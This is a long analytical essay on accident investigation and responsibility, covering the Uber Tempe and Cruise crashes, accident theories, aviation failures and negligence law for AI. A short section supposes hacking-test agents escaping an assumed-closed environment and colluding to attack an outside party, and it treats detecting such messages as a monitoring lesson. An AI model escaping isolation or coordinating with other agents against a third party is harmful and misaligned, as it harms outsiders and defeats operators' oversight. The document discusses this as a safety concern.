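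On this reading, the operator's phone use was a symptom of a larger problem. Uber's managers assumed an attentive operator with a hand above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and nothing in the system corrected that assumption when the actual operator didn't match it. Leveson sees this kind of mismatch between a controller's model and the process it controls behind many accidents.

STAMP gives no rule for when to stop the analysis or which constraint mattered most, a weakness its supporters rarely discuss. An analyst can always add another layer with another missing constraint, such as the politicians who set the regulator's budget. Stanton adds that the analysis takes a lot of time and knowledge, and that it suits technical failures better than human and organisational ones.

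### Eight methods on one crash

Stanton applied eight methods to the Tempe crash, including fault trees, the STAMP method and a bow-tie diagram. He recommends AcciMap, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen devised. The analyst writes the failures, decisions and actions behind a crash in boxes and sorts them into levels, from the equipment and the street up to governments and international bodies. Arrows between the boxes show how they influenced one another.

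One chain of events on Stanton's map starts with California, which revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars in a dispute over permits. Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to test in his state, where Uber set up the programme that ended in the crash. Proposals drawn from the map cover every level, from international standards for road tests to a rule that operators put their phones in the glovebox.

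Three human factors experts rated the methods, and AcciMap did best overall. Only AcciMap and the STAMP method covered every level from equipment to government. AcciMap also captured six of seven principles of how accidents arise, and the experts considered it the most practical. But as Stanton points out, the seven principles come from Rasmussen's own work, which gave his method, AcciMap, an advantage. The experts found strong evidence of reliability and validity only for fault trees. Stanton co-developed one of the methods rated below AcciMap, which counts in the study's favour.

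In that method, known as EAST, analysts draw networks of the tasks, people, devices and information involved and mark the nodes that performed poorly as "broken". Stanton counts 22 broken nodes out of 61, but there is no count for an ordinary evening to compare this with. One node is marked broken because the car did not monitor whether its driver was alert, and that must also have been true on the 73 loops the operator had completed without a crash.

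Stanton wrote before the NTSB had finished its investigation and relied on its preliminary report and the press. He lists an unlit street among the threats and proposes better lighting, but the NTSB later found that five of the six nearby street lights had been working. In a test at the same hour, a police officer driving the car could see a stand-in for Herzberg, in similar dark clothes, from 637 feet away. Stanton also writes that Uber switched off the Volvo system to avoid a jerky ride, whereas the final report gives radar and brake conflicts as the reasons. He reasonably says that such corrections would hardly change how the methods compare, but they do change which remedies make sense. None of the eight methods could have detected the errors, because each one arranges whatever facts the analyst puts in.

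### Would a bow-tie have predicted it?

A bow-tie diagram puts a dangerous event in the middle. Its possible causes are on the left, each with the barriers meant to stop it, and its possible consequences are on the right, with the measures that could still limit the harm. In Stanton's diagram of the Tempe crash, the event in the middle is the failure to detect the pedestrian. A distracted driver is one of six possible causes on the left, and the barrier against it is the law on distracted driving. The Volvo system is on the right, as a recovery measure that Uber had disabled.

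Engineers often draw bow-tie diagrams before a system enters service. Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023), in *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, compared the method with the NTSB's findings and concluded that it would not have been sufficient to reveal the danger, because it leaves several roles and causes unspecified. They argue that safety analyses usually concentrate on technical failures and include little about the people whose decisions lead to them.

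A bow-tie might list "operator monitors the road" as a barrier, whereas an analysis of roles also identifies who must make sure that she does, what that person has to check and how often. At Uber, supervisors looked at the video occasionally, mostly after somebody had reported a colleague. Ryan Conmy and colleagues propose writing such duties into the safety case, so that each one needs evidence, as a brake does.

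Their criticism seems right about how people commonly use bow-ties, but it is less convincing about the method itself, because an analyst could add "supervisor reviews an hour of video a week" to the diagram. They also started from a finished investigation, so they knew which roles to look for. An engineer at Uber in 2017 would have had to think of those roles unprompted, with either method.

### Five kinds of risk

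Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, collected 48 official, corporate and press reports on Tempe and coded them step by step, grouping similar details until a small number of broader categories remained. The result is a framework of five kinds of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (to do with knowledge) and cultural. Going by the ordinary meaning of these words, the facts of the crash fall into place roughly as follows:

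- Structural: Uber removed the second operator and the Volvo system, so everything that the software missed fell to one person.
- Organisational: Uber had no safety plan, and it could put new software on public roads without a defined set of track tests.
- Technological: the software discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the label.
- Epistemic: Uber did not know how often its operators looked away, although it had the video.
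- Cultural: according to press reports, operators felt pressure to drive as many miles as possible, and the company did not always act quickly on safety concerns.

The epistemic heading is the most useful addition, because a chain of events or a list of broken parts has no obvious place for something a company could have known but did not find out. The boundaries between the headings are loose, though, and the unwatched video could just as well go under organisational or cultural risk. Macrae also derived the framework from this crash, so its good fit with Tempe is no evidence that it fits other cases, and it would have to be tested on them.

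### What would have helped in 2017

These readings agree on most of what went wrong in the car. The software recognised the danger too late, Uber had disabled the factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, and the operator was not watching. They disagree about how far beyond the car to look. The wider models are better on this point, because somebody had decided on each of those three conditions months earlier.

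A method that explains a crash well does not necessarily help prevent one. AcciMap works backwards from an event, so a team using it in 2017 would have had to start from an imagined crash. Macrae's headings could have served as a checklist, but they are too broad to point to any particular part of the system.

STAMP's questions are more specific, and Uber's engineers could have asked them about their own design. One is when a one-second delay in braking is dangerous. At 45 mph the car covers 66 feet in that time, so the delay is dangerous whenever something is close and the operator does not react. Another is how anyone would know that the operator will react. The only feedback was the video, and if the trip in Tempe was typical, a few hours of it would have shown an operator looking down about a third of the time. Many of those glances were too short to matter, but even if she was unable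 to react for only a tenth of the trip, no engineer would accept a brake that was unavailable that often.

The company had other signs as well. Its occasional checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. But its crash record contained no warning of this kind. In 33 of its 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had hit the test car, and no test car had hit a pedestrian.

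Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable", and that the sequence of events was predictable "except for the exact time and place". He was right about the general risk, which Uber could have acted on. Sooner or later, a car whose software did not account for jaywalkers would meet one while its operator was looking away. But he overstated how predictable the details were. Hardly anybody would have predicted that the software would classify a woman by turns as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Nobody needed to, because an attentive second person in the car would have covered that case and many others.

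### A fallback that did harm

The fallback never came into action in Tempe, but it caused part of the injury in the Cruise crash described at the start. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, the robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath and dragged the person about 20 feet. According to the recall notice Cruise filed the following month, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and responded by moving the car out of traffic.

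Pulling over is sensible after a scrape, because a stationary car can cause another crash or block an ambulance. A chain of events for this case starts with the human driver who hit the pedestrian first. An analyst using STPA starts instead with the command to pull over and asks when it would do harm. The command is dangerous whenever a person may be under or beside the car.

In both crashes, the software's response depended on a label that was wrong. Better labels would help, but some will always be wrong, so a response that does not depend on them would help more. The Tempe car could have slowed for anything moving towards its lane, and the Cruise car could have stayed where it was after hitting something it could no longer track. Both rules would cause some unnecessary stops.

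### Software agents in a closed test

The same questions apply to software that does not control a vehicle. Suppose a company tests the hacking skills of 1,000 software agents in an environment it believes is closed.

The test assumes that the agents cannot reach outside systems and that each is isolated from the others. If both assumptions are false, the agents can work together to attack someone who has nothing to do with the test.

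Isolated agents should exchange no messages, so even one is a warning. But the warning helps only if somebody is checking for messages. Otherwise the company may first learn of the leak from the victim, even though the evidence was in its own logs, just as the evidence about the operator in Tempe was in Uber's video.

Companies isolate an agent during a hacking test to stop it from escaping, so an escape would be a foreseen failure with a safeguard that did not work. Macrae's epistemic category would cover a company's failure to keep checking the isolation because it assumed the isolation was working.

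### Only the crashes get a report

An investigation can establish details that crash rates don't show, such as the fact that Uber's software discarded positions. A single case can also refute a universal claim. The Tempe crash, for example, showed that a trained operator will not always step in.

It is much harder to learn from one case how common a problem is or how much it adds to the risk. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Investigators examined one of those trips in depth, so their report does not show how many jaywalkers the cars had handled well or how often other operators had watched their phones without consequence.

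Suppose 100 companies test automated cars, 80 of them manage safety badly, and 10 have a serious crash. If 8 of those 10 are badly managed, readers of the accident reports will see bad management in most of them and conclude that it causes crashes. Yet the crash rate is 10% in both groups, since 8 of the 80 badly managed companies crashed and 2 of the 20 well-managed ones did. Uber's safety culture very probably did contribute to Herzberg's death, because investigators traced the steps by which it did so. But their report does not compare Uber with the companies that were testing at the same time and did not kill anyone.

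Investigators know the outcome before they start looking for its causes, and hindsight makes each step seem more obvious than it was. Recorded data reduce this bias somewhat, because the log of the last six seconds is the same whoever reads it, but hindsight can still affect judgements such as "inadequate". Much of the data also comes from the company under investigation. Uber supplied the logs for the Tempe crash, and investigators could check only part of them against Volvo's own recorders.

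A report's effect depends on whether others act on it. Pennsylvania officials told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced the test guidance they published four months later. Arizona, where the crash happened, had not changed its requirements by the time the report came out, so other developers could still test there as Uber had.

Near misses would fill some of these gaps, but they are rarely investigated this closely. Macrae cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to get clear of the car, which takes about half a second at a normal pace. If she had set out half a second earlier, the phone, the disabled brakes and the missing second operator would all have been the same, but the NTSB would not have reported on them.

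## Sociological case studies: whether some accidents are unavoidable

Accident investigators look for things that somebody could have done differently, and in Tempe they found many. Sociologists have argued since the 1970s about whether there is always something to find. If there is, a good enough organisation could in principle prevent every accident. Otherwise, accidents will sometimes happen even when makers and operators have done everything that could reasonably be asked of them.

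### Warnings that nobody acted on

On 21 October 1966, a heap of coal mine waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan, buried a school and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Waste heaps in the area had slid before, and three years earlier local officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school.

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied the inquiries into Aberfan and two other disasters. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, summarizes Turner's conclusion that disasters are "failures of foresight" and follow warnings that someone could have acted on. Turner wanted to know why nobody acts on them. At Aberfan, the coal industry concentrated on dangers inside the mine, and its officials tended to dismiss complaints from outsiders.

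On this view every disaster is avoidable in principle, though Turner accepted that avoiding one is often very hard in practice. One reason is that people have to judge warnings before they know which one is right. If an agency receives 500 warnings a year and one of them precedes a disaster, investigators, who know which one was right, will ask why nobody acted on it but will rarely count the other 499.

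### Ordinary faults that combine

The American sociologist Charles Perrow broke with this view in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). His main case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves and cut off cold water to the cooling system. Backup valves were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that showed this. A relief valve then stuck open, while another light indicated that it had closed. (The official investigation found that this valve failed to close, though Downer writes that it failed to open.) The operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted.

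Valves stick and maintenance tags cover indicator lights all the time, usually without consequence. Perrow argues that the faults that lead to an accident can't serve as warnings, because beforehand they look the same as the many that do no harm.

A rough calculation shows why combinations of minor failures still matter. Suppose a plant has 10,000 minor parts, each out of order on one day in 1,000, independently of the rest. Any particular three are out of order together on one day in a billion, or about once in 2.7 million years. But the parts form about 167 billion trios. If 100,000 of those are dangerous, which is fewer than one in a million, a dangerous one will occur about every 27 years. Nobody can check 167 billion trios, and the next accident will almost certainly involve a different trio from the last.

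Perrow expects such accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts interact in ways that are unfamiliar or hard to see, and tightly coupled if effects spread quickly and leave little time to step in. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, since each step follows the last. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a failure in the sociology department won't spread to physics. Perrow rates nuclear plants and large aircraft high on both scales. He concludes that the only sure protection against accidents in some systems is not to build them.

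Even when an accident is unavoidable, the harm from it may be preventable. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material, even though no one had foreseen the combination of faults that caused the accident.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, instead studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and the crews of aircraft carriers. On a carrier, aircraft land on a short, moving deck with fuel and weapons nearby, and much of the crew is young and new. The researchers found that crews trained constantly, that several people checked the same thing, and that even junior sailors were allowed to stop a landing if they saw a problem.

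Managers can act on these findings, unlike most of Perrow's. But the researchers chose the organisations for their success, so the findings can't show how many less successful ones had the same habits. Carrier crews also get rapid feedback from many landings, whereas a reactor crew may never see a serious emergency.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the optimistic view by studying the control of American nuclear weapons, where the military had plenty of money and every reason to be careful. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) reports that Sagan found false signals from safety devices and backup systems had nearly set off nuclear wars. Each extra safeguard makes a system more complex and can fail in its own way.

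### Accepting a little more each time

Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger* describes how capable people can come to treat a warning sign as normal. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the rings, but on an early flight it scorched one. Engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the seal still had a margin, and kept flying. After that, they judged new damage against what they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance". On the eve of the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them. Vaughan found that most of those involved had followed the rules.

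Jens Rasmussen, the engineer who devised AcciMap, saw a more general pattern in which organisations under pressure to cut costs move towards the edge of safe operation. In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker calls this "drift into failure" and traces it in the case of Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-80 that crashed off California in 2000.

A long screw and nut in the tail set the angle of the plane's horizontal stabiliser. Without enough grease, the thread of the nut wears away, and if it goes completely, the pilots lose control. Mechanics had to grease the screw and also measure its "end play", the looseness that shows how far the thread has worn. The intervals between these jobs grew as follows:

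| Year | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between end play checks |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's original advice | 300 to 350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 1996 | About 2,550 | About 9,550 |

Every extension was modest compared with the one before, and the regulator agreed to the changes. The airline could measure the savings immediately, but nobody could see how much safety it had given up. Each uneventful year seemed to confirm that the last extension had been safe.

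Long intervals between greasings also make a single mistake more serious. The screw from the wreck showed no sign of adequate greasing at the last scheduled service, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. On the original schedule, one missed greasing would have left it without fresh grease for at most 700 hours.

Dekker argues that such accidents grow out of normal work, without incidents that anyone would think to report. This drift is hard to see from inside an organisation, but it can be foreseen. Dekker is right that a mechanic in 1996 had no reason to report a 2,550-hour interval, since it was the rule. But within a year of the first flights of the DC-9, from which the MD-80 descends, its maker had received reports of unexpectedly fast wear. In 1997, mechanics found the accident plane's end play exactly at the limit, then measured it again, got a better figure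 and released the plane. Nobody had to keep a record of these measurements over time. With a plot of wear against flight hours, each extension could have been judged by the condition of the screw instead of by the previous interval.

### Aloha Airlines flight 243

John Downer, a sociologist of technology, goes further than Perrow by arguing that accidents can be unavoidable even when a single well-understood part fails from a well-known cause. His main example is metal fatigue.

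On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of its roof tore off. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died. The pilots landed the plane with the first-class passengers sitting in the open air.

Engineers already knew that the skin of some early 737s could crack. They thought the danger was under control for two reasons:

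- Cracks grow slowly, so routine inspections would find one long before it became dangerous.
- If the skin did tear, the tear would stay small. Metal straps divided the fuselage into 10-inch squares and would turn a crack aside, so that a flap of skin opened and let the air out gently. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches.

Boeing had tested both beliefs. To check the straps, it drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised fuselage section to imitate broken engine blades, the source of the worst damage it expected. The skin flapped open as planned. To check fatigue, it pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number of flights in the plane's design life, and found no major cracks. The design also met the regulator's requirements.

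Neither test reproduced the conditions on the Aloha plane. The test section was new, properly glued and dry, whereas Boeing had built the plane in 1969 with an unreliable method of gluing the overlapping sheets of skin together. Salt water got into the gaps, corroded the metal and put extra load on the rivets, and tiny cracks formed around many rivet holes at once.

The mistaken belief was that a crack would grow to a medium size, when inspectors could find it, before it passed the design limit. Suppose a row of 50 rivets, an inch apart, has short cracks on both sides of every hole. Each crack is less than an inch long, so an inspector who finds a few of them sees nothing alarming. But when the sound metal between the holes gives way, the cracks can join almost instantly into one about 50 inches long. A crack can therefore go from nearly invisible to longer than the design limit without ever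 being medium-sized.

Downer counts this as an epistemic accident because the false belief about cracks was well founded, resting on laboratory research and decades of experience with aluminium aircraft. Boeing could have exposed the error beforehand only by testing many fuselages for decades, in every climate and with every possible manufacturing flaw.

The example is open to dispute. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the airline's maintenance programme, though Aloha replied that it had complied with the rules. The regulator had also ordered inspections of some of these joints in 1987, so it had foreseen that they could crack. But nobody seems to have expected that many small cracks could stop the straps from working. Whether the accident was foreseeable therefore depends again on how broadly one describes it.

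Downer accepts that others may read the case differently and says that his argument doesn't depend on it. If engineers must act on beliefs that they can't completely verify, some of those beliefs will be false, and some of the false ones will cause accidents. This argument seems hard to deny, but it doesn't establish how many accidents are of this kind. Downer thinks that many accidents, perhaps most, are avoidable organisational failures.

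### How the two kinds of unavoidable accident differ

Downer compares his category with Perrow's point by point:

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Ordinary faults that happen to combine | A reasonable belief that is false |
| Predictable beforehand | No | No |
| Most likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Will it happen again? | Hardly ever in the same way | Probably, until engineers correct the belief |
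| What engineers learn | Little that is new | Where their theory was wrong |

A panel made from a new composite material illustrates the difference between the categories. It has no interacting parts, so it is simple in Perrow's sense, but engineers have much less experience with it than with aluminium.

For an operator, the most important difference is whether the accident is likely to recur. The exact combination of failures at Three Mile Island may never happen again, but other old 737s had the same joints as the plane on flight 243. If that plane had vanished over the ocean, Downer argues, another would have failed in the same way. This had already happened with the de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. One broke up and fell into the sea in January 1954, and a second was lost the same way within four months, before anyone understood that stress was concentrating at the corners of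 the windows.

An epistemic accident may thus be avoidable the second time even if it was unavoidable the first. If an operator can't explain a failure, it is safest to assume that every other copy of the machine has the same flaw. Grounding the fleet is expensive, but it is most worth the expense when the copies are most alike, as cars running identical software are.

### Why a successful test can mislead

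Downer draws on sociologists who watched engineers run tests. Trevor Pinch pointed out that a test supports a prediction only if it resembles real use in every respect that matters. Engineers have to judge which respects those are, and they can't use the test itself to check that judgement. They could run a second test to see whether, say, salt air matters, but then they would have to judge whether that test resembles real use, so they can settle the question only through real use.

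A regulator's test of jet engines shows how much judgement goes into even a simple procedure. Technicians run an engine at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) reports that they use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still disagree about the species, number and speed of the birds.

Donald MacKenzie found similar doubts among engineers who tested American nuclear missiles. In private, those closest to the tests were sceptical that a successful launch showed how a missile would perform in a war. He also found that people further from the work tend to trust the results more, because they don't know what the testers had to assume. Brian Wynne, who studied how experts run hazardous technologies, found that they follow rules much less neatly than the public believes and often have to improvise in unclear situations.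 A regulator who reads only the final report of a test is therefore likely to be too confident in it.

Other scholars reply that this worry is only philosophical, since most machines work well most of the time. Downer agrees about ordinary machines. A washing machine that fails once in 10,000 hours is good enough, and small errors in its tests don't matter. But a critical aircraft system must fail no more than once in a billion hours, and at that level even a tiny doubt about the tests matters more than everything else.

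For example, suppose engineers estimate from tests and calculations that a system fails once in a billion hours, and they are 99.9% sure that they left out nothing important. If they did leave something out, the system fails once in 100,000 hours. The expected rate is then about 11 failures in a billion hours. About ten of those come from the 0.1% chance that the engineers left something out, and more tests of the same kind would not remove that chance.

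In 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash near Java, and all four engines stopped. They restarted after the plane glided out of the cloud. A 747 could fly fairly safely on one engine, so the industry had considered the loss of all four practically impossible and had trained pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The industry's calculation had treated engine failures as independent, and nobody had considered that ash could stop all the engines at once.

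### Can anyone refute the theories?

Critics complain that no accident record could count against Perrow's theory, because any accident in a complex, tightly coupled system confirms it, and a system without one may still have one later. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins adds that people can argue about whether any given accident was "normal", and that the theory covers few accidents and offers little help in preventing them.

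Hopkins has even disputed Perrow's main example, arguing that bad management is enough to explain Three Mile Island. Eighteen months before the accident, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn its customers, but the message never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. This fits Turner's account better than Perrow's, because although the exact combination of faults was unpredictable, its most damaging part had already happened once.

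Nancy Leveson and three colleagues criticised both camps in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They argue that Perrow is too pessimistic because he sees safety engineering mainly as adding backups, when designers can also remove hazards or loosen the coupling. They also argue that the Berkeley researchers confuse reliability with safety, since reliable parts can still cause an accident.

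Downer defends Perrow by arguing that a category can be useful even if people disagree about which cases belong in it. That is fair, but it means giving up the theory's claim to predict. The theory would be testable if someone could score systems for complexity and coupling beforehand and then compare their accident rates. But neither property has an agreed unit, and Downer concedes that his own measure, innovativeness, doesn't have one either.

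If tests can't establish extreme reliability, as his theory holds, airliners should crash far more often than regulators calculate. This prediction looks easy to check, and it appears to be false.

### The airliner objection

Regulators require new airliners to have no more than one failure in a billion hours. According to Downer, the tests and calculations used to approve them can't show that they meet this requirement. Yet airliners have since flown enough hours to check, and most types have met it.

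Downer answers that the figure doesn't really come from the tests. A new airliner closely resembles earlier ones, so regulators are in effect reading off the record of its predecessors. The book *Rational Accidents* by Downer develops this answer, which has three parts:

- Designs change slowly. Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them into airliners.
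- Airliners fly so many hours that even rare problems show up.
- The industry investigates its failures at great expense and corrects the design. Such lessons are often very specific, so they stay useful only if the next plane is much like the last.

Engineers thus learned to make one kind of machine extremely reliable, but Downer warns against assuming that they can do the same with other kinds. Only about 400 power reactors were working in 2011, and their designs varied widely, so nuclear regulators have to rely on tests and models, while aviation regulators only appear to rely on them.

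He offers Concorde, the supersonic airliner, as a test. It departed radically from earlier designs and had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, a far worse rate than that of ordinary jets. But a single crash is weak evidence, and the usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million. The crash, in which a tyre burst on take-off and ruptured a fuel tank, was also not clearly a case of a reasonable belief proving false, because burst tyres had already damaged Concorde's tanks several times.

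### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a harder test because it was a new version of one of the world's most extensively flown designs. *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020) describes two crashes. On 29 October 2018, a MAX less than three months old crashed 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

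Boeing had given the MAX larger engines. As the University of Michigan's *boeing 737 max* explains, the 737 sits so low that the engines had to go further forward on the wings, which made the nose tend to pitch up at times. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. MCAS read the nose's angle from one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. In both crashes the sensor was wrong, and the software pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds.

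Part of this fits Downer's theory well. The plane failed where its design had changed, and a second one crashed from the same cause within five months. But letting a single sensor trigger such a powerful response was a more basic error than misjudging how metal behaves, because engineers have known for decades that a critical function shouldn't depend on one part. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer himself attributes the crashes to "avoidable design shortcomings" and connects them with a change in Boeing's culture, in which financial managers gained influence over engineers. Understanding Society's *The 737 MAX disaster as an organizational failure* (2019) likewise interprets the public record as evidence of failures by the company and its regulator.

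The crashes also expose a weakness in Downer's answer, because slow design change protects passengers only if somebody correctly judges that the new plane is like the old one. Boeing certified the MAX by the easier route for changes to an existing design, and it had strong financial reasons to present the changes as small. Downer notes that no rule can fully define a "light modification". Engineers therefore have to judge whether one plane resembles another, as well as whether a test resembles service, and no test can check either judgement.

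The second crash is the clearer failure of the two because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had foreseen the risk. After the first crash, it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX only after another 157 people had died.

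### Self-driving cars and who learns from a crash

Aviation became safe partly because its lessons reached everyone who built or flew aircraft. In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Stilgoe asks whether the car industry learns in the same way. He examines the death of Joshua Brown in Florida in May 2016. Brown's Tesla was steering itself in Autopilot mode, a driver-assistance feature that he was supposed to supervise, when a white truck crossed the road in front of it. The car didn't detect the truck and hit its trailer at 74 mph. The public learned of the crash nearly two months later from a Tesla blog post, which described Autopilot as in a "public beta phase".

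Stilgoe treats putting self-driving cars on the road as an experiment on society and asks who gets to learn from it. Tesla collected the data and improved its own software, while regulators, rivals and other road users learned much less. He calls this a privatisation of learning and recommends that companies share data. He also warns that people tend to blame the user when a person and a machine fail together, which hides what the designers could have changed.

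Later events support his concern. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing its driver, Jeremy Banner. A truck crossing a road is a highly foreseeable hazard. Even if Tesla had reasonably believed in 2016 that its cars would detect one, it had good reason to question that belief by 2019.

Machine learning may also make it harder for engineers to learn from epistemic accidents, which is the one reassuring part of Downer's theory. After the Aloha accident, investigators could identify exactly which belief was false, and every airline could use that finding. A neural network derives its rules from examples, and Stilgoe notes that its makers often can't explain a particular output. When Google's software labelled photographs of black people as gorillas, the company's engineers could not pinpoint the fault. Engineers can retrain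 a network on the cases it got wrong and show that it now handles them, but they may not find out what else it gets wrong for the same reason.

Other researchers have applied the older theories to AI more generally. Federico Bianchi, Amanda Cercas Curry and Dirk Hovy argued in 2023 that AI systems are already complex in Perrow's sense, and will become tightly coupled as more of them act directly on one another's outputs. They consider a normal accident only a matter of time. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich drew on the Berkeley studies instead. He argued in a 2018 paper that people and AI doing high-risk work together must function as a high-reliability organisation, so the AI must help detect its own mistakes and the team's.

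These are arguments by analogy, and neither paper measures how often AI accidents are of the kind it describes. Coupling is partly a design choice. If one software agent can place orders that another carries out at once, an error spreads before anyone sees it. An hour's delay on large orders would give somebody time to cancel them. Downer's conditions are harder to meet. Airliners built up their safety record over decades of small changes, while AI developers replace their models every few months, and much of what users have learned about one model's failures may not apply to the next.

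## Law: who answers for harm that nobody predicted

A court has to decide who pays for an accident, even if sociologists leave open whether it was avoidable. In the United States, an injured person usually sues for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) lists what that person must prove: the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, the breach in fact caused an injury, and the connection between the two was close enough to make liability fair ("proximate cause"). Courts consider foreseeability when deciding duty, breach and proximate cause, but apply it differently in each.

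### Duty, breach and proximate cause

A judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, a 1928 New York case, a railroad guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring a woman some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railroad owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen a danger to her. Judge Andrews disagreed, arguing that people owe a general duty of care and that a jury should consider foreseeability when deciding proximate cause.

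Most American states still consider foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty of care, but Arizona and Wisconsin have stopped doing so. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case, so a defendant can win there before a jury hears any evidence. Kentucky's courts gave up a similar approach because judges were dismissing too many claims.

A jury usually decides whether the defendant breached the duty. It weighs how likely and how severe the foreseeable harm was against the precautions available. It doesn't need to find that anyone could have foreseen the exact injury. Suppose two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they created the same range of dangers.

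To decide proximate cause, the jury considers whether the injury was of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk. Courts have applied this test broadly. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable, though hardly any analyst would have listed it as a hazard. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, adds that courts in many states instead consider whether the defendant's conduct created or increased the risk.

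### One death, two descriptions

Abungu imagines a hospital that lets an autonomous software agent schedule its surgeries. It moves a heart patient who needs urgent surgery down the list, and the patient dies. To make the example more specific, suppose the hospital had introduced a new form that left the "urgency" field blank, and the agent treated a blank as "not urgent".

The family's lawyer will describe the accident broadly, so that it looks foreseeable, and the developer's lawyer will describe it narrowly:

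| Question | The family's lawyer | The developer's lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | A scheduling agent can obviously harm the patients it schedules | Nobody could have known that a later form would put this patient in danger |
| Breach | The developer could cheaply have tested how the agent handles missing data | No developer can test every form that every hospital may introduce |
| Proximate cause | Late treatment is exactly the harm that scheduling errors cause | The hospital's new form caused the death |

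In New York, the developer might win on the question of duty alone. If the case reached a jury, the family's best argument would probably be the one about missing data, because it identifies a specific test that somebody could have run and still covers forms that didn't exist yet.

The family's broad description would not be enough to win every case. If the new schedule had sent a porter down a different corridor, where a loose ceiling tile fell on him, the developer would probably win on proximate cause, because falling tiles are not among the risks that make scheduling errors dangerous.

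### Do learning machines leave a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. People are responsible for a machine's actions only if they have enough control over the machine. But a machine that changes its own rules as it learns can act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Several legal scholars reason similarly. Abungu cites Yavar Bathaee, who asks how the law can expect a "reasonable person" to foresee what a system's builders cannot.

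This argument concludes too quickly that harm is unpredictable because the actions that cause it are. A zoo needs a fence around its tiger because the keeper can foresee that it might attack someone, even without being able to predict what it will do next.

According to Abungu, Maarten Herbosch and Gabriel Weil both accept a more general kind of foresight. Herbosch thinks it is enough that a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm, and that negligence law needs only targeted changes. Weil would hold developers liable if they could have anticipated the general risk, a test he applies to proximate cause. It is hard to decide how broad the category may be. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues note that it isn't clear how courts will decide this for AI, so two judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same accident.

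### Unpredictability as a design choice

Abungu wants to go further. He argues that developers should not escape liability by pointing to their systems' unpredictability, because they chose it. Engineers always leave some things out of a design. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the water comes from. AI developers similarly choose neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers over simpler programs whose steps a person can follow, because the networks perform better. When they train a system by rewarding good results, they also give up specifying what it will do in each situation.

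Abungu argues that unpredictability caused by a system's complexity still results from a choice, because developers chose to build something so complex. The fact that the whole industry builds systems this way doesn't help developers either, since courts have often found an industry's usual practice careless.

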